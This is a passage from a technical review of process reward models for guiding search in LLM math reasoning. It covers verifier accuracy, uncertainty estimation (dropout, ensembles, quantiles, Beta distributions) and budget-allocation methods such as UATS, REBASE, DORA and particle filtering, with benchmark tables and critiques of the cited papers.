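The beam-search tests used Qwen3-1.7B as the solver and kept the number of surviving prefixes fixed, increasing only the number of continuations per prefix. All the verifiers in the table except the Qwen PRM are based on Qwen3-4B, and the accuracies are for MATH-500.

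| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Beam search, 16 candidates | Beam search, 48 candidates | Best-of-N, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.5 | 74.8% | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| RSP | 65.8 | 76.0% | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Step labels, plus the outcome at the last step | 61.5 | 75.4% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Step labels only | 56.6 | 62.3% | 61.4% | 76.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 46.3 | 68.5% | 69.9% | 78.6% |
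| Outcome label copied to every step | 37.6 | 73.1% | 74.9% | 77.9% |

Tripling the number of candidates raised accuracy by 3.8 points with RSP. No other verifier in the table gained as much as 2 points, and accuracy fell slightly with the PRM trained only on step labels. On a second test, Gaokao, RSP gained 4.4 points. A better verifier may let a search benefit from extra candidates, but even with RSP, generating three times as much text raised accuracy by only a few points.

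The best-of-N column averages the results for 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions. That is an average of about 50 solutions, or about as much text as a beam search with 48 candidates generates. Best-of-N did better than beam search with every verifier except RSP, where beam search led by 1.5 points, or seven or eight problems. Beam search guided by the PRM trained only on step labels did worse than a single unguided solution from the same solver, which is right 65.8% of the time.

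*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) introduced the conditional reward model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer given the steps so far. In that paper's beam searches, the model's lead over other verifiers grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 100. In the table, however, a version that the RSP team retrained does worse than copying the outcome label to every step. New verifiers have tended to beat others in the papers that introduced them, so a comparison by outsiders would be more informative than another such result.

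### Whether better error-finding improves the search

In the table, the verifier trained on copied outcome labels is poor at locating errors, with an F1 of 37.6 compared with 56.6 for the PRM trained only on step labels. But beam search scored 74.9% when guided by that verifier and only 61.4% when guided by the PRM.

The same study includes a controlled comparison of two versions of RSP, one trained on the human step labels alone and the other on the outcome labels alone. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 58.3 and 56.2, but their beam search accuracies, averaged over the two tests, were 59.7% and 69.5%. Adding more outcome-labelled solutions to the full version's training data also raised its search accuracy from about 69% to more than 72%, while its F1 hardly changed. Outcome labels carry information about which prefixes lead to right answers, which a search needs and F1 doesn't measure.

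Across PRMs from different developers the relation looks stronger. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues ran greedy search and best-of-8 with the same solver for each of these:

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Greedy search | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 41.0 | 40.4% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 43.8% | 47.7% |
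| R-PRM-7B | 70.4 | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 46.8% | 48.0% |

The two PRMs with an F1 above 70 guided the search best, which agrees with the trend Liu and colleagues found. Below that level, F1 predicts search performance poorly, and an increase from 42 to 57 coincided with slightly worse results. Best-of-8 beat greedy search with all six PRMs, and majority voting, which scored 48.0%, beat greedy search with five of them. With R-PRM, greedy search came within 0.2 points of best-of-8, but R-PRM writes an analysis of every candidate step, and greedy search has many more candidates to check than best-of-8 does.

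## Measuring how far each score can be trusted

Even the best PRMs misjudge some steps, but a search could limit the damage if it had an estimate of how reliable each score was. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a MATH problem, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76, so a greedy search would have kept the wrong one. When Song and colleagues scored both steps repeatedly with small random changes to the PRM, the wrong step's scores had a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 0.18), while the correct step's had a variance of only 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03).

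### Doubt about the score and chance in the outcome

A score of 0.5 may mean that the solver succeeds half the time from this prefix. This chance in the outcome is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much the PRM learns. The same score may also mean that the PRM's training data included nothing similar, so the PRM can't reliably judge the prefix. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more relevant training data would reduce.

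Song and colleagues separate the two with the law of total variance. Let $y$ be 1 if the solver reaches the right answer from prefix $h$ and 0 otherwise. Many settings $\phi$ of the PRM's weights would fit the training data $D$ about equally well. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid h,D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid h,\phi)\right]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\phi}\left(\mathbb{E}[y\mid h,\phi]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

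Since $y$ is 0 or 1, a PRM that scores the prefix $r$ implies a variance of $r(1-r)$. The chance part is the average of $r(1-r)$ over the settings, and the epistemic part is the variance of $r$ itself. Suppose five equally well-trained PRMs score two prefixes:

| Scores | Average | Chance | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

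The total variance is 0.25 in both rows because it depends only on the average score, so you can't tell from a single score how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. If 0.85 and 0.76 are the average scores in the MATH example, the total variance is larger for the right step (0.18) than for the wrong one (0.13). But the epistemic part is less than 1% of the total for the right step and a quarter of the total for the wrong one.

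A search may also need to distinguish uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about its correctness from the two kinds above, as Guo, Tsai and Lin do in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*. They consider it unclear whether existing measures suit the different aims of a search.

### Estimating the doubt

Training many PRMs just to compare their scores would be expensive. Song and colleagues approximate this with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal units, usually only during training. They leave it on during scoring, so each of $K$ passes over the same prefix gives a slightly different score $R_k(h)$. The average and variance are

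$$\bar R(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(h), \qquad \sigma^2(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(R_k(h)-\bar R(h)\right)^2.$$

In tests with seven passes, the best dropout rate was about 7% for the Math-Shepherd PRM and 10% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The variance depends on this rate as well as on the PRM's epistemic uncertainty, so users have to tune any variance threshold for each PRM. Seven passes also give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed with a true variance of 0.002, the estimate exceeds 0.003 about 17% of the time.

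Ensemble methods compare several trained scorers. Qiao and colleagues attach several scoring heads to one language model, so a single pass gives all the scores. They add a different fixed random network to each head to stop the heads from becoming identical. The heads should then disagree most on prefixes unlike the training data.

Both methods detect unfamiliar steps better than familiar mistakes. If every head learned from the training data that averaging the two speeds is a sound way to begin the car problem, they would all score that wrong step near 0.80, and the variance would be low.

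Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, replace the usual average prediction with a cautious one. Their PRM predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, for prefixes that look alike to it. For quantile $\beta$, a prediction $r$ and a measured success rate $p$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,r-p).$$

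At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size. Suppose the PRM can't distinguish ten prefixes, eight of which succeed with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.1. Their average success probability is 0.66, but the 10th percentile is 0.1.

Park and colleagues use the low quantile to decide how many solutions to sample. If each succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

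$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance, the average of 0.66 calls for five solutions and the low quantile of 0.1 calls for 44. Five solutions would give only a 41% chance from one of the two poor prefixes.

Noise from the rollouts also affects the quantile. If every prefix had a success probability of 0.5 and the developer measured each with eight rollouts, the 10th percentile of the measured rates would be 0.25.

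Park and colleagues fitted Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to each solver's own rollouts on 500 MATH training problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the solver, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the PRM's median prediction and the success rate) fell from 0.101 to 0.082 on MATH-500 and from 0.289 to 0.072 on two years of the AIME. Simple rescaling worked less well on the AIME because it applies the same correction to every prefix with the same score.

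A low error on the AIME doesn't prove that the PRM can distinguish good steps from bad ones. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems per attempt, so a PRM that always predicted failure would have a Brier score close to zero.

Park and colleagues note that best-of-N and beam search need only the right order of the scores. Their calibration helps mainly with deciding how much to sample. On MATH-500, best-of-N with a budget set by calibrated scores used 23% to 64% as many samples as best-of-64 and scored 0.7 to 2.2 points lower. When the uncalibrated scores set the budget, it stopped after about one sample and did no better than a single attempt.

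### A Beta distribution over the success probability

Six successes in eight rollouts and 60 in 80 both give a success rate of 0.75, but the larger sample is stronger evidence. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM, BetaPRM, to express this difference. For each prefix it predicts a Beta distribution over the success probability, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The standard deviation is

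$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Treating the successes and failures as the two parameters of the distribution makes $\kappa$ equal to the number of rollouts:

| Evidence | $\mu$ | $\kappa$ | $\sigma$ | Central 90% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.144 | 0.48 to 0.95 |
| 60 of 80 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.048 | 0.67 to 0.83 |

On a new prefix there are no rollouts to count, so BetaPRM has to predict $\kappa$ from the text. It learns to do so from training prefixes with 16 rollouts each. With $\alpha = \mu\kappa$, $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$ and $B$ the Beta function, the probability it assigns to $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts is

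$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;N-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Training raises the probability assigned to the observed number of successes. If only 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, the first distribution in the table assigns that result a probability of about 0.7% and the second about 0.015%. The loss therefore penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. Adding a penalty on high $\kappa$ when $\mu$ differs from the measured success rate improved best-of-16 accuracy by about one point.

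Unlike a quantile of measured rates, this model accounts for rollout noise. But its $\kappa$ doesn't measure a shortage of training data. Suppose that half the prefixes of some type always succeed and half always fail, and the PRM can't tell them apart. The best fit is $\mu = 0.5$ with $\kappa$ near zero, and more examples wouldn't change it. If every prefix of the type had a success probability of 0.5, the best fit would have the same $\mu$ but a very large $\kappa$. So $\kappa$ shows how much similar-looking prefixes differ in their chance of success, which is useful to a search. On an unfamiliar prefix, though, it is a guess like any other output of the PRM.

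### Disagreement among written checks

A verifier that writes out its checks can produce several different ones for the same step. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct write ten critiques of each of 1,152 steps from PRM800K. Each critique ended in a verdict. If $p$ is the average probability of the verdict "error", the entropy

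$$H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

is highest when $p$ is one half and zero when every verdict is certain and the same.

A wrong verdict had higher entropy than a right one in about 68% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues isolate the epistemic part by subtracting the average entropy of the separate verdicts from the total. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic if ten critiques are each certain but split five to five, and not at all epistemic if all ten give an error a 50% chance. The epistemic part identified the verifier's mistakes almost as well as the total did, which suggests that most of the detectable mistakes come from gaps in the verifier's knowledge.

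A detector that orders 68% of pairs correctly still misses many mistakes, including any that all ten critiques make. Ye and colleagues leave its use in search to later work. The earlier example, a beam search with 240 candidate steps, would need 2,400 critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model, ten for each step.

### Scoring doubtful candidates again

Song and colleagues put their dropout estimates to work in a search called Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search, or UATS. At each step $t$ of the solution, it does the following:

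1. The PRM scores every candidate seven times with dropout on.
2. The search classes a candidate as doubtful if its scores vary more than a threshold, and as trusted otherwise.
3. It gives each doubtful candidate an optimistic score, $\bar R(h) + 0.3\sqrt{2\ln t/K}$. If this is no more than 0.04 below the best average score among the trusted candidates, the candidate qualifies for extra passes.
4. It divides a budget of extra passes among the qualifying candidates in proportion to the exponential of their optimistic scores divided by 0.5.
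5. It divides the next continuations among all candidates in proportion to $e^{\bar R(h)/0.2}$, using the updated averages.

The published threshold is 0.003. The formula compares it with the standard deviation, but by that test both steps in the MATH example would be doubtful. The threshold separates the two steps only if it is compared with the variance.

At step 5, seven passes give a bonus of about 0.20, so a doubtful candidate qualifies if its average is at most 0.24 below the best trusted candidate's. At step 1, the bonus is zero because $\ln 1 = 0$, and the margin is 0.04. The margin for doubtful candidates is therefore smallest at the first step, where a wrong choice may exclude every correct solution.

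Uncertainty about a candidate's score affects how often the PRM scores it, but doesn't directly affect how often the solver extends it. Suppose the search divides 16 continuations between the two steps in the MATH example, and extra scoring passes leave the wrong step with an average of 0.85 and the right step with 0.76. The wrong step gets ten continuations and the right step gets six. The right step survives because the rule in the last stage spreads continuations widely, which it would do even without an estimate of uncertainty.

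Extra passes mainly reduce the random error in the average score. With a standard deviation of 0.18 per pass, the wrong step's average has a standard error of 0.07 after seven passes and 0.04 after 20. If the PRM scores the step too high on average, more passes will estimate that average more precisely but won't correct it.

Song and colleagues measured 571 milliseconds to generate a 56-token step and 32 milliseconds for one scoring pass, so they count one step as equal to 18 passes. Seven passes then add 39% to the time it takes to generate a candidate step. These times depend on their hardware and small batch size of four. The earlier comparison counted tokens processed instead, and by that measure seven passes by a PRM of the solver's size would take at least as much compute as generating seven steps.

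They paired each of five solvers, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with each of three PRMs. The table averages accuracy over these 15 pairings and over budgets of 4 to 256 candidates. DORA, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested, divides the budget among distinct directions of reasoning.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
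| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS, learned settings | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.7% for the last MATH-500 figure, but the 15 published results average 72.4%. With fixed settings, UATS beat DORA in 29 of 30 comparisons. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the average lead there is less than one problem, although UATS led with every pairing.

In the learned version, a small network sets the thresholds, budgets and other settings at each step. Song and colleagues trained it on MATH problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and slightly penalizing computation. They compared six sizes of this network for one solver and PRM. Accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 86.5%, compared with 84.7% for the fixed settings. The main results use the best of the six, so part of the advantage of learned settings may come from choosing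 the size by its accuracy on the test problems.

Removing the uncertainty estimate from the fixed version lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8 points in three solver-PRM pairings, with the largest drop for a Llama solver with the Math-Shepherd PRM. However, this test replaced seven passes with one, so it removed the benefit of averaging as well as the uncertainty estimate. Averaging alone can help a search, as it did with ThinkPRM. A fairer control would average the same total number of passes, spread equally over all candidates. The comparison also omits majority voting, which has beaten guided search in several other studies.

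### What the regret proof assumes

Song and colleagues argue that accounting for uncertainty also changes how errors build up over a solution. The regret at a step is the success probability of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the search chose.

One analysis of ordinary greedy search assumes that an unfamiliar candidate appears at each step with probability $\varepsilon$. When one does, the search chooses wrongly with probability at least $\rho$, and each wrong choice lowers the final chance of success by at least $\Delta$. Over $T$ steps, the expected loss is at least $T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, this lower bound is 5 percentage points after ten steps and 10 after twenty. The bound grows linearly because the analysis assumes the same minimum loss at every step.

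For the uncertainty-aware search, the PRM scores each candidate $K_t$ times at step $t$. The search picks the candidate with the highest $\bar R_t(h) + U_t$, where $U_t = \sqrt{2\ln t/K_t}$. Let $R^*(h)$ be the true success probability, $h^*$ the best candidate and $\hat h$ the one chosen. If every average is within $U_t$ of the truth, then

$$R^*(h^*) \le \bar R_t(h^*) + U_t \le \bar R_t(\hat h) + U_t \le R^*(\hat h) + 2U_t.$$

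The regret at step $t$ is therefore at most $2U_t$. If $K_t$ grows in proportion to $t$, the total regret grows no faster than $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$, which is slower than $T$.

The bonus $U_t$ is the same for every candidate scored equally often, so adding it doesn't change their order. The search picks the candidate with the highest average score, and the variance $\sigma^2$ doesn't appear anywhere. The proof therefore shows a benefit from averaging more passes, but not from exploring doubtful candidates.

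It also assumes that the scores are unbiased, meaning that the average over infinitely many passes equals the true success probability. If the averages can be off by up to $b$ in either direction, the same inequalities bound the regret by $2U_t + 2b$. The bound on the total regret then includes $2\varepsilon bT$, which again grows linearly in $T$. Park and colleagues found that PRMs overestimate success, especially with weak solvers and hard problems, so the assumption fails in the cases where the search most depends on it.

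Even with unbiased scores, the bound is too loose to be informative for short solutions. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $K_t = t$, its main term allows a loss of about 2.8 over ten steps, but a probability can't fall by more than 1. The tested fixed-settings version of the search also starts with seven passes at every depth, so it doesn't follow the increasing schedule that the slower growth depends on.

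### A different method with the same name

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, also calls its method UATS but reports a negative result. It trains a separate process uncertainty model to predict when a PRM's scores are unreliable. The search then generates more continuations from the prefixes whose scores this model flags as unreliable.

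The uncertainty model performed well on held-out data similar to its training data, but it did not improve the search. Search using the model only matched ordinary beam search when the solvers were instruction-tuned. With solvers trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using the model made results worse as computation grew.

The workshop paper suggests that the shift caused by search makes the uncertainty model unreliable along with the PRM. Yu and colleagues had already found that guided search falls behind repeated sampling as the search grows, and the uncertainty model is applied to the same unusual prefixes. An uncertainty model that misses only a few bad steps can still fail in a large search. In the earlier example, 1% of a solver's steps contain an error the PRM can't detect and receive the highest scores. If an uncertainty model catches 80% of these steps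 and the search discards them, the chance that a flawed step ranks first among 64 candidates falls from 47% to 12%, but with 256 candidates it is back up to 40%.

Song and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned solvers, so their results don't conflict with the failure on solvers trained by reinforcement learning. But the two papers disagree about whether uncertainty helps with instruction-tuned solvers. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues average several scores for each candidate, which may help even when the variance predicts errors poorly.

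Park and colleagues also found that less computation gave better results with two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from the output of a solver trained by reinforcement learning. Reducing the number of continuations when the calibrated PRM predicted success raised beam search accuracy on MATH-500 from 70% to 85% for one model and from 83% to 87% for the other, with less than 40% of the computation. Like the workshop paper, this suggests that large PRM-guided searches work poorly with such solvers. The sizes of the gains are less certain because the setup may have cut long solutions short. One of the models solved only 14% of the AIME problems per attempt, far below the 63% that Liu and colleagues reported for it on the 2024 exam.

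### Exploring a doubtful step or marking it down

Song and colleagues want to give doubtful steps another chance, while Qiao and colleagues lower the scores of such steps. Qiao and colleagues combine the scores $r_m$ of their heads in two stages. They first give more weight to the heads whose predictions best fit the rollout results. If two heads predict 0.8 and 0.5 for a prefix and 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the result is about seven times as likely under the first head's prediction, so that head gets 88% of the weight. New prefixes have no rollouts, so a small network predicts the weights, $w_m$. This network could fail on unfamiliar prefixes for the same reasons as any other learned measure of doubt.

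They then shift the weights towards the lower scores:

$$w'_m \propto w_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta_2}.$$

Suppose three equally weighted heads score one prefix at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and all score another at 0.68. The first prefix has the higher plain average, 0.70 against 0.68. With $\beta_2 = 0.2$, the first prefix's score falls to about 0.59 and the second's stays at 0.68, so the second ranks higher. When the heads' scores differ only slightly, the reduction is roughly their variance divided by $\beta_2$.

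Qiao and colleagues tested this on problems with images, using InternVL3-8B as the solver. Their method's Brier score averaged 0.173 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.209 for a standard PRM and 0.225 for BetaPRM. Best-of-16 accuracy was 56.5% with their method, 55.7% with BetaPRM, 55.0% with the standard PRM and 54.3% with majority voting. Leaving out the shift towards lower scores lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. BetaPRM predicted success rates less accurately than the standard PRM but chose slightly better answers, which fits Park and colleagues' point that ranking doesn't require calibrated scores.

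Qiao and colleagues intend the downward shift to correct for cases where the solver used in the search is weaker than the one that made the labels. The shift can do this only where the heads' estimates differ. If every head gives 0.80 to a prefix from which the weaker solver succeeds 20% of the time, the score stays at 0.80.

Whether a doubtful score should go down depends on whether it is high or low. Statistics offers a standard rule for a noisy but unbiased score, which is to pull it towards the average of similar candidates, and further the noisier it is. Suppose the true success probabilities of a solver's candidates average 0.40 with a variance of 0.0225, and treat the variance from dropout as the error variance. The adjusted score is

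$$0.40 + \frac{0.0225}{0.0225+\sigma^2}\,(\bar R-0.40).$$

The table applies it to the two steps from the MATH example and to two invented ones:

| Step | Score | Variance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a high score | 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.59 |
| Right, in familiar wording | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Right, in unusual wording | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, in familiar wording | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.26 |

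The rule lowers the doubtful high score and raises the doubtful low one, which puts both correct steps ahead of the wrong ones they compete with. Song and colleagues show real cases of both kinds, including a correct step that received a low, uncertain score because it was phrased unusually. Qiao and colleagues' method would lower that step's score further. Marking down doubtful steps is therefore right among the top candidates, where overrated steps are concentrated, but it can wrongly discard unusual steps that the PRM has underrated.

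Exploring can still be better than any adjustment when the search can gather more information before committing. Suppose prefix A has a known success probability of 0.6, and prefix B's is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the search must choose immediately, A is better because B averages 0.5. If the search can first extend B and determine which probability is correct, it can continue with B when the probability is 0.9 and return to A otherwise. Its chance of success is then the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75.

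That gain depends on getting new information. If the PRM has a blind spot and scores B's continuations highly in both cases, the search keeps B and succeeds only half the time. Scoring again with the same PRM therefore provides weak evidence. A different verifier, an exact calculation, or a program that checks finished solutions would provide stronger evidence.

Uncertainty about a prefix's success probability also makes repeated sampling from it less useful. Four completions from a prefix with a known success probability of 0.5 include a right answer 94% of the time. For B, whose success probability is uncertain but also averages 0.5, the figure is only 67%, because if the prefix is bad, all four completions are likely to fail. If a search will use its whole remaining budget on one prefix, and the averages are equal, it should choose the prefix whose success probability is more certain.

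Li and colleagues use both approaches, including on problems with images. When choosing among finished solutions, their method lowers the scores of those with many doubtful steps. With each of four base models for the PRM, this selection beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points in best-of-16. Their adaptive version generates solutions in batches and stops when the leading solution's pessimistic score exceeds the optimistic score of every other solution. Otherwise, it takes the solution with the highest optimistic score among the others, cuts it at its first weak step, or at its most doubtful step if none is weak, and samples new endings from there.

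The adaptive version was more accurate than ordinary best-of-16 in all eight comparisons and used 17% to 34% fewer tokens. Without early stopping, sampling from doubtful prefixes was less accurate than best-of-16 in six comparisons and tied in two, so the accuracy gain depended on early stopping. Li and colleagues suggest that extra candidates can mislead an imperfect PRM once a reliable answer has been found.

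These results support marking down doubtful solutions when choosing the final answer. They don't show that a search should mark down doubtful partial solutions, because neither Li and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues used their scores to prune those. Exploring is easier to justify early in a search, provided that the search has spare computation and can gain information that the PRM doesn't provide.

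## Keeping more candidates alive when scores are doubtful

A search can allow for unreliable scores without estimating how doubtful each one is. It can leave the PRM as it is and spread its computation over more candidates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, work out when spreading pays. If the solver samples $B_i$ completions from prefix $i$, and each succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one correct solution is

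$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i)^{B_i}.$$

Suppose the search can afford two more completions and has two prefixes, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5.

| | Both from the better prefix | One from each |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are exact success probabilities | 84% | 80% |
| Each prefix either always succeeds or never does | 60% | 80% |

In the second row, a score of 0.6 means that 60% of such prefixes always succeed, so a second completion from the same prefix adds nothing. Wang and colleagues model the cases in between with a Beta distribution around each score, using a higher concentration $\kappa$ for more trustworthy scores. Here the two choices are equally good at $\kappa = 5$, so the search should split its completions if each score is worth less than five rollouts of evidence.

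### Choosing at random, weighted by score

The simplest change is to draw the surviving prefixes at random, with better chances for higher scores. Yu and colleagues give prefix $i$, with score $v_i$, a chance of

$$\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes the chances more equal. This costs no extra computation. In the car problem, the first steps A to D scored 0.80, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.55, and only D could lead to the right answer. If the search draws two different prefixes, the chances are:

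| Temperature | Chance of keeping D | Chance of keeping A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top two | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 97% |
| 1 | 49% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% |

The last column shows the drawback of sampling. If the PRM had been right about A, a draw at temperature 1 would have discarded the best prefix 41% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also tried completing each prefix once and scoring the finished solution. If $r$ is that score and $v$ the score of the prefix, the search ranks prefixes by

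$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)v.$$

They tested both remedies on searches that kept eight of 64 candidates, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the solver and the outcome-trained value model as the verifier. The table shows the gain in selection accuracy, in percentage points, when viable candidates were available.

| | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, held out | Level 5, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $T = 0.1$ | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
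| Random, $T = 1$ | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, $T = 10$ | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One rollout, $\lambda = 0.5$ | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One rollout, $\lambda = 1$ | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At temperature 10, a prefix with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one with a score of 0, so the draw is nearly uniform. It still kept a viable prefix more often than taking the value model's eight highest-scoring prefixes did, probably because those eight tended to resemble one another.

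These gains apply to single selection stages, not finished searches. Drawing candidates blindly at every stage would leave the finished solutions descended from only a few first steps, as in the earlier calculation with random scores. The results suggest that a search should rely less on the value model when problems are unfamiliar, but they don't show which temperature would work well for a whole search.

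The rollout helps less, and completing every candidate at every stage makes the solver write 5.5 times as much text for ten-step solutions. The same verifier also scores the completed solution, so the rollout delays the judgement until the end of the solution but adds no independent check of the answer.

### Dividing the budget instead of pruning

Hugging Face used diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) to split the budget among separate subtrees. DVTS divides the candidates into groups and extends the highest-scoring one in each. An overrated step can take over its own subtree but can't displace prefixes in the others. With two groups of two in the car problem, D survives if it is grouped with C, but not if it is grouped with A or B. DVTS needs no more scores than beam search.

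Reward Balanced Search (REBASE) has no fixed number of survivors. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, divide the next $B$ steps among all current prefixes in proportion to $e^{R_j/T_b}$, where $R_j$ is the PRM's score for prefix $j$:

$$W_j = \mathrm{round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right).$$

Whenever a solution finishes, the search lowers $B$ by one. Take $B = 4$ and $T_b = 0.2$ in the car problem:

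| First step | Score | Next steps under beam search | Next steps under REBASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

D's second step scores 0.90, while the other three continuations score 0.70, 0.62 and 0.60. D then gets two of the next four steps, and the search can finish with 40 km/h after writing twelve steps, the same number as the beam search that failed. But the result depends on the temperature. At $T_b = 0.05$, rounding gives all four steps to A, which is worse than beam search.

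With weighted voting over the finished solutions, REBASE beat independent sampling on MATH-500 using fewer solutions. The solver Llemma-7B reached 46.8% accuracy with 32 REBASE solutions and 45.5% with 256 independent ones. Mistral-7B reached 45.0% and 42.8% in the same comparison. The advantage came from the harder problems, and the two methods performed about equally on the easiest two of the five MATH difficulty levels.

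Wu and colleagues report a roughly sevenfold reduction in computation for Llemma-7B. Their counts seem to leave out the 34-billion-parameter PRM, since the computation per solution rises in proportion to the solver's size even though the same PRM scored every solver's work. Including the PRM would hardly change the ratio with caching, but without caching it would shrink the reduction on ten-step solutions to a factor of about 1.4.

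REBASE favours approaches that many candidates share. Suppose that the solver averages the two speeds in 14 of 16 candidates and chooses a length for the road in the other two, and that all 16 score 0.6. REBASE gives 14 of the next 16 steps to the first approach, because the solver happened to write it more often. Direction-Oriented Resource Allocation (DORA), which Wang and colleagues propose, is designed to give each approach eight.

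To do so, it compares the candidates with an embedding model and converts their similarities $S_{ij}$ into a measure of uniqueness,

$$\gamma_i = \frac{e^{S_{ii}/T_s}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/T_s}}.$$

The factor $\gamma_i$ is close to 1 for a candidate unlike any other and close to 1/14 for one of 14 near-copies. DORA multiplies each REBASE weight by $\gamma_i$ before dividing the budget. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the best split of the budget between approaches, but they assume that all candidates within an approach have the same score. In practice, DORA also needs an embedding model that can tell different mathematical ideas apart when the wording is similar.

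They compared the methods on MATH-500, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the solver and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM:

| Method | Candidates per step | Accuracy | Computation (10¹⁴ operations) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 256 | 63.6% | 28.6 | 345 s |
| DVTS | 256 | 62.0% | 30.3 | 253 s |
| REBASE | 256 | 67.4% | 31.1 | 490 s |
| DORA | 64 | 68.7% | 8.9 | 124 s |

REBASE beat beam search by almost four points while using 9% more computation. DVTS did slightly worse than beam search, although Hugging Face had found it better at large budgets with a solver of the same size. The table may overstate DORA's saving, because REBASE might also have done nearly as well with 64 candidates. DORA was still the most accurate at every budget tested.

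### Particle filtering

Particle filtering combines random selection with a fixed population. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, run it as follows:

1. The solver writes one step for each of $N$ prefixes, which they call particles.
2. The PRM scores every extended prefix.
3. The search draws $N$ prefixes with replacement, giving each a chance proportional to $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. A good prefix may appear several times and a poor one may disappear.
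4. The solver extends each copy separately, and the process repeats until all the solutions finish.

With caching, the solver generates about as much text as it would for $N$ independent solutions. In the car problem with four particles, at least one copy of D survives the first resampling step 67% of the time. Systematic resampling, which uses evenly spaced points along the cumulative probabilities instead of four separate draws, raises this to 96%.

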